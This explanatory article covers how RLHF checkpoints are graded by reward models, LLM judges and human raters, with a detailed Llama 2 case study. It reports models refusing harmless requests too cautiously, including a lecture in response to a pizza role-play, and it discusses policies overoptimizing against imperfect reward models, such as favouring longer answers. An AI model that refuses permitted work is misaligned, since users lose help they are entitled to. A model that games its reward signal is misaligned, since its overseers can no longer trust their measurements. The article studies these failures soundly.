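# Automatic Evaluation During RLHF and Human Evaluation Before Release

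## How RLHF training proceeds in rounds, and why each round is graded

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards responses that people prefer. Developers apply it to a model that can already predict text and, usually, answer questions in a conversational format. They use it to teach things that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone, the right amount of detail, when to refuse, and which of two correct answers a reader would prefer. Developers collect people's choices between responses and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those choices. They then use its predictions to adjust the original language model, which is called the policy.

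In early 2023, RLHF received most of the attention given to training after the initial large-scale text prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one of several components of this later training, alongside instruction tuning (imitation of example answers) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Each of these methods produces many slightly different versions of a model, and somebody has to decide which to keep.

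### One round, from prompts to a chosen checkpoint

A round begins with prompts, which should resemble what users will ask. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), drew mainly on text that customers had typed into OpenAI's own interface. It used at most 200 prompts per user and split the data by user, so no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations and chose between two responses at every turn.

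For each prompt, the current policy, sometimes along with older variants, writes two or more responses, and a person picks the best one. Ranking the responses instead yields more data per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The choices are noisy, since any two of those labelers agreed only about 73% of the time.

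Next comes the reward model. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. For every pair that a person has judged, training lowers the quantity

−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Behind the formula stands the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which σ of the score difference is the probability that a judge prefers the first item to the second. Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 1. The predicted probability of the human choice is then 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the gap widens to 3, the probability is 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. If the model has the two the wrong way round, with a gap of −1, the loss is 1.31.

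The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 7 from the score of every response to another also leaves it unchanged, because nobody compared responses to different prompts. The data therefore determine how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt, but not the absolute level of the scores, which developers set by convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with labelers' demonstrations.

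Comparing two checkpoints' scores is meaningful when both answer the same prompts and the same reward model scores them, because the arbitrary constants in the scores cancel. If the average rises from 1.1 last month to 1.4 this month, but the reward model or the prompt set has changed, the increase supports no conclusion by itself.

With a reward model in hand, developers update the policy. It writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Without a brake the policy can drift towards text unlike anything in the human comparisons, where the scores mean little. KL divergence measures the drift: it is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response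 is under that policy than under the starting one. The KL penalty subtracts a multiple of that logarithm from the reward, so that training maximises

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

with π the trained policy, π₀ the starting policy and β the strength of the brake. A response that has become twenty times likelier than it was at the start has a log ratio of about 3, so with β at 0.1 it loses 0.3 points of reward. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to the kind that the reward model saw in its own training.

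Developers save the policy at intervals during such a run, and each saved version is a checkpoint. They also repeat runs with different learning rates, β values, data mixes and random seeds, so a single round can easily leave a dozen candidates. The last one may not be the best. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and had labelers judge all of them. As the penalty weakened, quality rose and then fell, while the reward model's predictions stayed high. Researchers call this overoptimization. The team therefore ends the round by picking one checkpoint to build on.

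Then the cycle repeats. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the first reward model was trained only on outputs from the initial, weaker policy. As the policy improves, its responses move into a range of high scores where the reward model no longer matches human preferences well. People therefore label a batch of the new outputs, and the developers refit the reward model before training the policy again. The paper calls the procedure effective but expensive and slow. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes the same loop as online iterative RLHF and credits Anthropic's Claude project and Meta's Llama 2 with showing its benefits. Bai and colleagues updated both their reward models and their policies about once a week, and crowdworkers rated the resulting models well above ones trained on a fixed dataset.

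The 2026 recipes that Lambert describes have fewer successive versions and more specialists than earlier ones. Developers train separate models for separate domains, then merge them by training a final model to learn from all of them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra draws on more than ten such specialists. This approach probably spreads the problem of selecting checkpoints across more models without eliminating it, since each specialist has its own checkpoints and the merged model must be graded too.

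### Three uses of a judge

An automatic judge is either a reward model or an LLM judge, which is a general language model prompted to score responses or choose between two. Developers use these judges in three ways, and the same number can mean quite different things in each.

One use of the score is as a training signal. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the score over thousands of sampled responses, so it amplifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge overrates long answers, for example, training makes answers longer.

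Developers can also use a judge to choose between existing checkpoints. The judge only needs to rank them correctly on a shared set of prompts. A wrong choice loses some quality and perhaps a week, but the next round may correct it.

Using a judge's scores as evidence for release is more demanding, because the claim is that users will prefer the new version to the one they have. The scores support that claim only to the extent that someone has checked the judge against human ratings on similar outputs.

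Ouyang and colleagues faced all three decisions in the InstructGPT project and did not treat them alike. They used their reward model to supply the training signal. They also used its score on validation prompts to pick the instruction-tuned model from which reinforcement learning started, and to pick checkpoints of the rival models they trained on two public task collections, FLAN and T0. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a preamble that would make plain GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team chose the preamble with the highest reward-model score. For the paper's main claim, though, they asked labelers to compare responses on prompts from customers who were not represented in the training data.

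Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and fitted a reward model on each half. They trained policies against one model, the training judge, and scored them with the other, an independent judge, meaning one with no part in training the policy it evaluates. The two agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the training judge gave higher scores, a gap that its scores alone would not have shown.

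### Why loss curves and benchmarks do not settle the matter

Instruction tuning already produces a loss on held-out example answers, but this loss does not reliably track what people like. Ouyang and colleagues found that it began to worsen after a single pass through the data, yet further passes improved both the reward-model score and human ratings, so stopping at the lowest loss would have kept a worse model. Stiennon and colleagues explain why loss and human preference can diverge. A loss of this kind measures how closely the model reproduces a reference text word by word, and it does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym.

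They also measured how such scores behave as models improve. ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs when both summaries came from models trained by imitation. When both came from models trained with human feedback, it agreed on about 50%, which is no better than chance. The log probability that the imitation-trained model assigned to each summary did no better. Their reward model still agreed with labelers on 62% of these pairs, a modest result but above chance for the better models, where developers need help.

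During reinforcement learning, everyone watches the average reward. Training optimizes this number directly, so a rise shows that the optimizer works, but it does not show on its own that readers would agree the responses have improved.

Benchmarks of knowledge and skill have the advantage of coming from outside the training loop, but they don't measure which responses labelers prefer. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-3 model on FLAN and another on T0, both large compilations of standard language tasks. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses to the FLAN model's in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model's in 79%. This is partly because such collections consist mostly of classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. RLHF also lowered scores on several public tests,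 including reading comprehension and French–English translation, even though labelers preferred the new model. Mixing ordinary text prediction back into training recovered much of the lost benchmark performance and hardly changed the labelers' preferences.

Benchmark scores and human preference do not always trade off, either. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, RLHF hurt small models across a range of standard tests but helped large ones on many of the same tests. A benchmark result therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether people will prefer a model. Developers still need benchmarks to catch regressions, which are capabilities that have got worse since the previous version. The datasets in these experiments are old and current suites are much harder, but a test that only checks correctness still cannot show which of two correct answers a reader would choose.

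### The two-tier process

Having people compare every checkpoint with the current model would take too long. Neighbouring checkpoints differ little, and it takes about 2,500 comparisons for a true preference rate of 52% to differ from an even split by two standard errors. Eight checkpoints would therefore need 20,000 comparisons. At an assumed three minutes each, that is 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 full-time raters. The same raters often also supply preference data for the next reward model. Training would have to either wait for the results or continue without them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem one step earlier, in the evaluation of reward models. The real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and ask people about the result. The paper calls this "prohibitively expensive", so it introduces a set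 of cheaper substitute tests.

Teams commonly use an automatic judge to grade every checkpoint during development and human raters to grade the few that might be released. Suppose a team makes eight checkpoints a week and can run one human study a month. Each week the judge scores all eight on the same held-out prompts, and the team carries the best one forward. After four weeks the judge has scored 32 checkpoints, and the team picks the best remaining one as a release candidate. Raters then compare its responses with those of the model now in service, without knowing which is which. Because they see only one of the 32 checkpoints, their study can stop a bad candidate but can't recover a good checkpoint that the judge ranked fifth in the second week.

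### Where the practice came from

Researchers put together the parts of this process between 2017 and 2023, on models far weaker than today's. Lambert traces modern RLHF to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents in Atari games from human choices between clips of behaviour. Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020. They described a repeatable loop of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and training a policy, though in practice they revised their procedure as labels accumulated. They measured success by how often people preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author. A model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback won 61% of those comparisons, against 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. The training data alone took thousands of labeler hours.

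InstructGPT extended the recipe in 2022 from one task to general instructions, using human ratings as the main measure and reward-model scores to choose among models during training. The reward-model and policy steps could be repeated continuously, but most of the comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's process, published the next month, ran on a regular weekly cycle. Bai and colleagues converted crowdworkers' choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, to place successive models on one scale, and used their reward models to judge whether each week's data was improving.

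By mid-2023, practitioners treated a rising reward as the default sign of progress during training, but they were uneasy about it. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a newsletter post from that July, reported that typical reward models were 65–75% accurate on held-out human choices and warned that training against such a model can go on too long. The writer's team was trying to run automatic tests after every pass of reinforcement learning, including MT Bench, a set of chat questions graded by a language model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, describes using reward models to choose among versions and human raters to evaluate the major ones.

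## The Llama 2 project: reward-model scores for every round, human raters for major versions

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models, between January and July 2023 and released it for research and commercial use. It is a good case study of the two-tier process because Touvron and colleagues published the size of every batch of human comparisons, the accuracy of their reward models and the results of a large human study. They also described several faults that had not shown up in the scores.

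### Fourteen weekly batches

The team started with instruction tuning on 27,540 example answers. The tuned model's answers were often as good as those annotators wrote, so the team stopped collecting examples and moved the annotation effort to comparisons.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses and had to pick one. Annotators also marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better or unsure". Each response came from a different variant of the model, with different sampling settings, which made the two responses less alike. Annotators followed separate instructions for helpfulness and safety. In the safety task, they tried to write prompts that would provoke harmful answers, then picked the safer response.

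The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the fourteenth because Meta added more annotators and they got faster with practice. The total was 1,418,091. Interconnects estimated the cost at about $8 million, after correcting an earlier figure of about $20 million. As the model improved, annotators rated one response only negligibly better, or were unsure, in a growing share of pairs because both responses were now usually good.

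The team trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a response can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a clear explanation of how a Ponzi scheme operates scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. The team trained both models on Meta's own comparisons and on public preference datasets.

The team held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set. The table shows the percentage of these comparisons on which each reward model agreed with the annotator, where guessing would give 50%.

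| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| All pairs | 63.2 | 64.5 |

The reward models did well when one response was plainly better, but little better than guessing when the two were close. People also agree less on close pairs, so no judge could score very high on them. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the model. This is reasonable for training, where the reward model picks the best of many varied samples. Choosing between two versions of the model is harder, since similar training recipes tend to produce similar responses. Averaging over hundreds of prompts cancels much of the random error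 but doesn't remove consistent bias.

### Five versions

The team produced five RLHF versions, V1 to V5. In each round it trained several ablations, which are variants that differ in some part of the training method, and had to pick the best. It first compared how much each one raised the latest reward models' scores, and later asked human raters to check major versions. Touvron and colleagues give cost and speed as their reasons. The final stage of training for a 70-billion-parameter (70B) model took 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours, so new candidates could appear every day or two.

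The latest reward models were trained on the responses most similar to the current policy's. However, plotting progress from V1 to V5 still requires scoring all five versions with the same reward model.

The team also used the reward models to train the versions that those models ranked. Up to V4, the team trained by rejection sampling. The newest 70B model wrote several answers to each prompt, the best available reward model scored them, and the top-scoring answer became a training example. The smaller models were trained on these answers too. After V4, the team added PPO on top of rejection sampling. PPO used the safety score as the reward for prompts that the team had tagged as risky and for any response with a safety score below 0.15. In all other cases, it used the helpfulness score. On the safety test set, 89% of the responses below that threshold were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe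 responses scored above it.

The Llama 2 project used both reward models to train the chat model and to evaluate it, so a rise in their scores was weak evidence of improvement.

The team trained V3 only on answers from V2. The models were still improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. The team noticed this by reading outputs, and from then on it added top-scoring answers from all earlier versions to the training data. Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the problem, though they give no figures.

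They link the fault to forgetting, in which a network loses a skill that its new training data no longer covers. Interconnects describes it as overfitting to the reward model. The remedy of bringing back older answers fits forgetting somewhat better. Reward models had selected those answers too, so if they undervalued good rhymes, the older answers would have done little to restore the skill. Under either explanation, an average score over hundreds of mixed prompts was unlikely to reveal a problem with rhyme.

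### Four checks on the scores

Touvron and colleagues recognised the danger of relying on a score they were also training the model to raise. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and describe four checks.

One compared reward-model scores directly with human judgments. Three annotators rated answers to a set of helpfulness and safety prompts on a seven-point scale, and the team plotted the average reward-model scores against those ratings. The team concluded that the reward models were well calibrated overall, meaning that answers with higher ratings also received higher scores. The plot suggests that a single score had some meaning on its own, which the training loss alone does not guarantee. But a score that tracks quality from poor to excellent can still fail to separate two good checkpoints.

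The team also used a more general reward model, which it trained on various public preference datasets. If the policy had learned to exploit quirks of the in-house reward models, its scores from them should have risen without a matching rise from the general model. However, the in-house models were also trained partly on public data, so all the models could share some errors. The general model may also have been poor at predicting human preferences. Two publicly available reward models matched the preferences of Meta's annotators on only 52.8% and 53.8% of helpfulness pairs, and Touvron and colleagues do not report a figure for their own general model.

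The team also used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge from outside the project. It showed GPT-4 a response from Llama 2-Chat and one from ChatGPT, in random order, and asked which was better. GPT-4 should be more neutral than the reward models, which had helped to train Llama 2-Chat. But on the held-out helpfulness pairs, GPT-4 agreed with Meta's annotators only 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for Meta's own reward model.

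Finally, the team drew responses from both the new version and the previous one for the next batch of annotation, and people compared them on new prompts. This required no extra annotation, because the team needed the comparisons for training anyway. Of the team's checks, this one depended least on any automatic judge. However, its results arrived only after the team had chosen a new version to sample from, and the paper does not include them.

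### The human study

The team collected more than 4,000 prompts for its human study of helpfulness. The comparison with ChatGPT used 1,917 single questions and 2,256 multi-turn conversations, covering factual questions, writing, language assistance, recommendations and dialogue. To make the conversations fair to both models, annotators produced them by talking to ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat, or a combination of the two.

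Raters saw each prompt with two responses, labelled only A and B in random order. They judged which was better, meaning helpful while also safe and honest. Their seven options ran from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three people rated every pair. The team had earlier tried five and found no significant change in the results or how well raters agreed.

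The 70B model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%. The smaller Llama 2 models did better against open models of similar size. The 7B model beat MPT-7B-chat on 60% of prompts, and the 34B model beat Vicuna-33B and Falcon-40B on more than 75%. Touvron and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of between 1% and 2% for the study.

Raters often disagreed. The team measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance and gives partial credit when two ratings are close on the scale. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The values ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and were lowest for closely matched models, such as Llama 2-Chat 70B and ChatGPT. The reward models were also least reliable on close pairs. Averaging over thousands of prompts still gives a fairly precise win rate, but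 the judgment on any single pair is weak evidence of which response is better.

Touvron and colleagues list several limits of the study. Four thousand prompts cannot cover everything people ask of a chat model, and different prompts or instructions might have given different results. Raters judged only the last response in a conversation, so they did not assess whether the model had helped someone complete a task over several turns.

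According to the same list, the prompts also included no coding or reasoning, although one of the published examples, a percentage problem about jelly beans, is labelled "reasoning". The lack of coding questions probably favoured Llama 2-Chat. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, the 70B model before chat training solved 29.9%, while GPT-3.5, the model family behind the version of ChatGPT in the study, solved 48.1%. With a realistic share of programming questions, ChatGPT might well have come out ahead.

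Human raters can also reward qualities other than the one developers want to measure. Llama 2-Chat did better than ChatGPT on factual questions, but the team found that in some cases both answers were correct and raters had preferred Llama 2-Chat's style. The team warns that these results do not measure how often either model invents facts. It found no trend in win rate with the number of turns or the total length of prompt and response.

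The team ran a separate human study of safety. Three raters judged responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts on a five-point scale, and a response counted as a violation if most of them gave it one of the two lowest ratings. Agreement was much higher here, at 0.70 to 0.95, and highest for models with few violations. Touvron and colleagues caution that they used their own content standards, which probably favoured their own model.

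More than 350 people also took part in red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful responses. The team repeated the exercise over several months as it released new models internally. For the 7B model, the number of successful attacks fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. Meta delayed releasing the 34B model because there had not been enough time to red-team it, even though raters had clearly preferred it to its open competitors.

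### GPT-4's 60% and the raters' 52%

GPT-4 gave the final Llama 2-Chat a win rate of more than 60% against ChatGPT, while human raters gave it 36%. Part of the gap comes from counting, because the human figure doesn't count ties as wins, and ties made up 31.5% of the results. Counting each tie as half a win raises the human figure to about 52% (36 + 15.75), and dropping ties raises it to about 53% (36 out of 68.5). The two methods give similar results because wins and losses were almost equal.

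Ties could matter more for GPT-4. According to the caption of one of the paper's charts of GPT-4 results, the team removed ties and divided wins by wins plus losses. If the 60% was calculated the same way, splitting the ties would bring it closer to 50%. For example, if GPT-4 had called a quarter of the pairs ties and Llama 2-Chat had won 60% of the rest, splitting the ties would give 57.5%, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

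The prompts also differed. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on a validation set of 584 prompts, while the raters used more than 4,000. With 584 prompts, sampling error alone gives the estimate a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The validation set may also have contained more of the kinds of requests that Llama 2-Chat handled well.

The system prompt, the standing instruction that a chat model receives before the user's first message, could also account for much of the gap. In the main human study, the team gave ChatGPT the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat, which told the model to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. When the team repeated the study with no system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single questions. Touvron and colleagues do not specify which setup they used for GPT-4's comparison.

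Random mistakes by GPT-4 are a poor explanation, because they would have pulled the win rate towards 50% and made Llama 2-Chat's lead look smaller. If the raters' 52% were also the true figure for GPT-4's prompts and settings, then GPT-4 must have consistently favoured something about Llama 2-Chat's responses that the raters valued less. The published results do not include human and GPT-4 judgements of the same pairs of responses, so they cannot be used to separate such a preference from the effects of the different prompts and settings.

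Both results support the claim that Llama 2-Chat 70B was at least competitive with that version of ChatGPT on general, mostly non-technical requests, but not the claim that people would prefer it 60% of the time. Even its lead in the human study is uncertain. The lead was about two points over an even split, slightly more than the reported sampling error, but changing one system prompt moved the win rate by eight points. A confidence interval accounts for the limited sample of prompts but not for choices like the system prompt.

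### Testing the claim of no divergence

Touvron and colleagues report that they had not yet seen their reward scores diverge from human preferences, and they suggest that repeated model updates may have helped prevent it. Their evidence makes a large divergence unlikely. If a new version had been generally worse than the one before, annotators comparing the two in the next batch would probably have preferred the older one, and the team was checking for this. The final model also performed competitively in the human study, which would have been difficult for a badly overoptimized policy.

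A smaller divergence would have been much harder to detect. The paper contains no series of human ratings for V1 to V5 to compare with the reward scores. Stiennon and colleagues could detect overoptimization in their earlier summarization experiments because labelers judged every policy in the series. Meta's published human results compare finished models with competitors, so they cannot show whether a large rise in reward between, say, V4 and V5 brought a large improvement for readers or almost none.

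The in-house reward models gave Llama 2-Chat the largest lead over ChatGPT, GPT-4 gave it a smaller one, and the human raters gave it the smallest. Inflated reward scores would produce this order, so it is a reason for suspicion, but differences in prompts and settings might also produce it.

Excessive refusals are the clearest example of a problem that might not show up in the average scores. The team trained six variants of the model with increasing amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples, and kept the helpfulness data fixed. The average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level, which suggested that the extra safety data had not made the model less helpful. But when people talked to the models, they noticed that the ones trained on more safety data answered some harmless questions too cautiously.

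To measure false refusals directly, the team then trained a classifier to detect refusals and wrote 210 borderline prompts that sounded dangerous but were harmless, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, which is a kind of sweet. With more safety data, the false refusal rate on these prompts rose from 15% to 27%. On the ordinary helpfulness prompts, it never exceeded about 0.05%, which is far too low to noticeably change an average.

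The helpfulness reward model scored at least one of these refusals correctly. In one prompt, the user asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. The variant trained with half of the safety data played along and scored 0.81 for helpfulness. The variant trained with all of it declined and lectured the user about respecting other people's tastes, and scored 0.04. The test set contained too few prompts of this kind for the average to show the problem. Testing on a set of borderline prompts exposed it, which a more accurate reward model would not have done.

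Meta knew before the release that its safety tuning sometimes went too far, and said so in the paper. Users noticed within days. The newsletter Interconnects described refusals to explain how to make spicy mayonnaise or how to "kill" (stop) a running computer process. Its writer wondered whether system prompts were partly to blame, and linked the behaviour to training for too long against an imperfect reward model. The helpfulness study had compared overall preferences on general prompts, so its win rate did not show how often users would meet such refusals.

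## Choosing between checkpoints with an automatic judge

Meta's team used its newest reward models to pick the best variant in each round of Llama 2-Chat training. Variants from the same round often differ by only a few points, and careless scoring can easily introduce errors that large.

### From prompts to a logged choice

The first step is to fix a set of prompts and keep them out of training. The set should include both typical requests and the kinds that have caused trouble before. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a paper on training for helpfulness and safety as separate goals, describes a set with three parts: prompts written for 14 safety categories, prompts from public datasets that the developers had excluded from training, and 10% of the prompts from each phase of red teaming.

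This isn't enough if developers study the failures on those prompts and then write training examples to fix them. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026), which describes building a small Tamil–English chat model, separates prompts that inspired training data, prompts that only helped to choose a checkpoint, and prompts that did neither. Three rounds of training on observed failures improved replies to some of the prompts that had exposed them. For example, a helpline number appeared in 7 of 10 replies to users in distress, up from none. But on 50 everyday prompts that had played no part in training or selection, an LLM judge marked about 22 replies usable after the three rounds, compared with 21 before.

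Every checkpoint then answers every prompt with the same system prompt, temperature and length limit. One option is to remove sampling randomness with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token. Even then, only 68 of 100 replies matched when Kumaresan and colleagues ran one check on two machines. They therefore regenerated the older models' replies on the hardware they used for the new models.

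Identical settings can still favour one model. A limit of 512 tokens cut off ten replies from Google's Gemma 4 E4B-it and none from the other models in the comparison, and the team's rubric counted every cut reply as unusable. Touvron and colleagues found that the best temperature for drawing high-scoring samples changed during RLHF. The settings planned for the released product are usually the sensible choice, because people will use the model with those settings.

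The judge scores or compares the responses, and the team computes an average score or a win rate. For a win rate p on n prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) if there are no ties. Meta's helpfulness validation set has 584 prompts, so a win rate near 50% on it would have a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points.

Both the average score and the win rate are worth computing, because a new checkpoint can have a higher average than the old one and still lose most comparisons. For example, if it scores 0.1 lower on nine prompts and 2 points higher on a tenth, its average is 0.11 higher although it loses nine comparisons out of ten.

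The team also breaks the results down by topic, response length and safety. These slices are noisy because each has fewer prompts. If 584 prompts cover ten topics equally, each topic has about 58, and the margin of error grows from about four points either way to 13. At least one of the ten topics will often look bad by chance, so a poor result in one slice is a reason to read those responses or run a larger targeted set, but is rarely enough to reject a checkpoint.

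Finally, the team chooses a checkpoint and logs how it did so. The log needs basic settings such as the temperature, token limit and prompt template. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined published results for 5,816 models and found at least one such setting missing in 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The log also needs the exact version of the judge and its prompt, the result on every item, and the scores of the checkpoints that lost, which are necessary for estimating later how much of the winner's lead was luck.

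### Reward models, pairwise judges and rubric graders

| Judge | Input | Output | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A prompt and one response | A number with no natural zero | Scoring many checkpoints quickly |
| Pairwise LLM judge | A prompt and two responses | A preference or a tie | Comparing a checkpoint with a reference or with the previous version |
| Rubric grader (an LLM judge with written criteria) | A prompt, a response, the criteria and sometimes a model answer | A mark on a scale, or pass or fail | Checking whether responses are acceptable, and why they fail |

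A reward model takes little effort to run and gives repeatable scores. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single score is not the probability that a response is good. A rule such as "keep any checkpoint that averages above 1.5" has no fixed meaning until someone has matched the scores to human judgments.

Pairwise judges avoid this problem because their output is already a preference. However, they cannot show whether both responses are bad. Rubric graders can, but their marks depend heavily on the format. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, in 30 combinations of dataset and judge. Each scale agreed best with human ratings in at least one combination, so none could be assumed best in advance.

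They also compared two ways of scoring a response from the judge's probabilities. A hard score is the judge's most likely mark, while a soft score is the average of all the marks, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge gives a 3 a probability of 40%, a 4 a probability of 45% and a 5 a probability of 15%, the hard score is 4 and the soft score is 3.75. Soft scores agreed better with people's ratings in most of the combinations, probably because they preserve small differences that hard scores lose. A team can choose the scale and scoring method using a small set of human-rated responses, but should then keep both fixed, since changing either partway through a round alters the measurement.

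Ranking checkpoints differs from rejection sampling, which picks the best of several responses to one prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) argues that overall agreement can be the right test of a judge that ranks whole models, but does not validate the judge's choices among responses to the same prompt. A team that uses one judge for both tasks needs to check it on both.

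### Comparing scores across reward-model versions

Retraining a reward model can change both the zero point of its scores, which is only a convention, and their unit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from a model of noisy judgments in which the scale of the noise is set to 1. A one-point gap therefore always predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scored response, however noisy the annotators are.

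Suppose the old reward model gave the better of two responses a 60% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41 between their scores. If annotators become more consistent, the new reward model might predict 75% for the same two responses, a gap of 1.10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists subtracting the average score as one adjustment for reward models. This would correct the zero point but leave the gap at 1.10.

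The new reward model may also reward different features of a response. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) proposes a check that takes one pass of scoring. The team samples about 16 responses per prompt from the current policy and scores them with both reward models. Within each prompt, it then computes the covariance between a feature of the responses, such as length, and the change in score (new minus old). A positive covariance for length means the new model rewards long answers more than the old one did.

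The team can make the checkpoints comparable again by rescoring all of them with the newest reward model or by reporting each one's win rate against the same reference responses. The figures below are invented to show the difference.

| Checkpoint | Score from its own round's reward model | Score from the newest reward model | Win rate against a fixed reference, judged by the newest reward model |
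|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 38% |
| Round 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Round 3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 55% |

In the first column of scores, round 3 looks worse than round 2 only because a different model scored it. Rescoring the responses with the newest reward model corrects this, and is easy if the team has saved them. But that model may score the oldest responses less accurately, since they are less like its recent training data.

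Win rates are easier to interpret, because 50% means the checkpoint and the reference are level. Touvron and colleagues plotted versions of Llama 2-Chat this way, with ChatGPT as the reference and their own reward models as judges. The model passed 50% on both helpfulness and safety after V3. The same judge must still make all the comparisons. The reference also needs replacing once checkpoints beat it almost every time, because the win rate then has little room to rise.

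Some teams compare each version with the one before it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a series of chat models in public use, reports that new versions had win rates of 53.6% to 57.6% over the previous version when judged by a reward model, but only 50.2% to 52.5% when judged by people. Win rates from successive comparisons can't simply be added together. Under the Bradley–Terry model, five successive win rates of 55% imply a 73% win rate over the original version. Real preferences may not be that consistent, so only a direct comparison with the original can confirm the figure.

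Rubric graders have a similar problem. Kumaresan and colleagues gave their judge several models' replies to a prompt together, and the same checkpoint scored 38.0, 36.7 and 34.3 out of 100 in three different groups. They compared scores only within a group.

### Order, length, repeated passes and pairing

Pairwise judges can favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Touvron and colleagues randomised the order of the responses they gave GPT-4, which stops this bias from consistently helping one model but leaves some noise. Kumaresan and colleagues instead ran their judge on every pair twice, once in each order. They scored each judgment +1 if it favoured the new model, −1 if it favoured the old one and 0 for a tie, then averaged the two scores, so a judge that always picks the first response produces an average of 0.

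The net preference is the average over all prompts, multiplied by 100. A net preference of +10 equals a 55% win rate when each tie counts as half a win. The two judgments on a prompt are not independent, so the team computed its intervals by resampling prompts, keeping both judgments together.

Length needs a separate control because reward models often give longer responses higher scores. A team should at least report average length next to the win rate. It can also compare only pairs of similar length, or fit a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the difference in length and use it to estimate the win rate at equal length. If a checkpoint wins 56% overall but only 51% at equal length, most of its lead is associated with longer answers. Those answers may still be better, since some prompts call for more detail, so both figures are useful. Skimming the longest responses usually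 helps explain the gap.

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same text. Kumaresan and colleagues ran their judge four times on the same 100 replies from one checkpoint, at a temperature of 0, which is meant to minimise randomness. It marked 57 replies usable the first time, then 46, 49 and 52. In the first pass, the checkpoint had its largest lead over an earlier model, which scored 45, and much of that lead disappeared in the later passes. Averaging several passes reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias or make up for having too few prompts.

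A paired analysis, in contrast, gains precision from data that the team already has. Some prompts are hard for every checkpoint, so the team should subtract the two scores on each prompt before averaging. The standard error of the average difference is then

√((s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B)/n)

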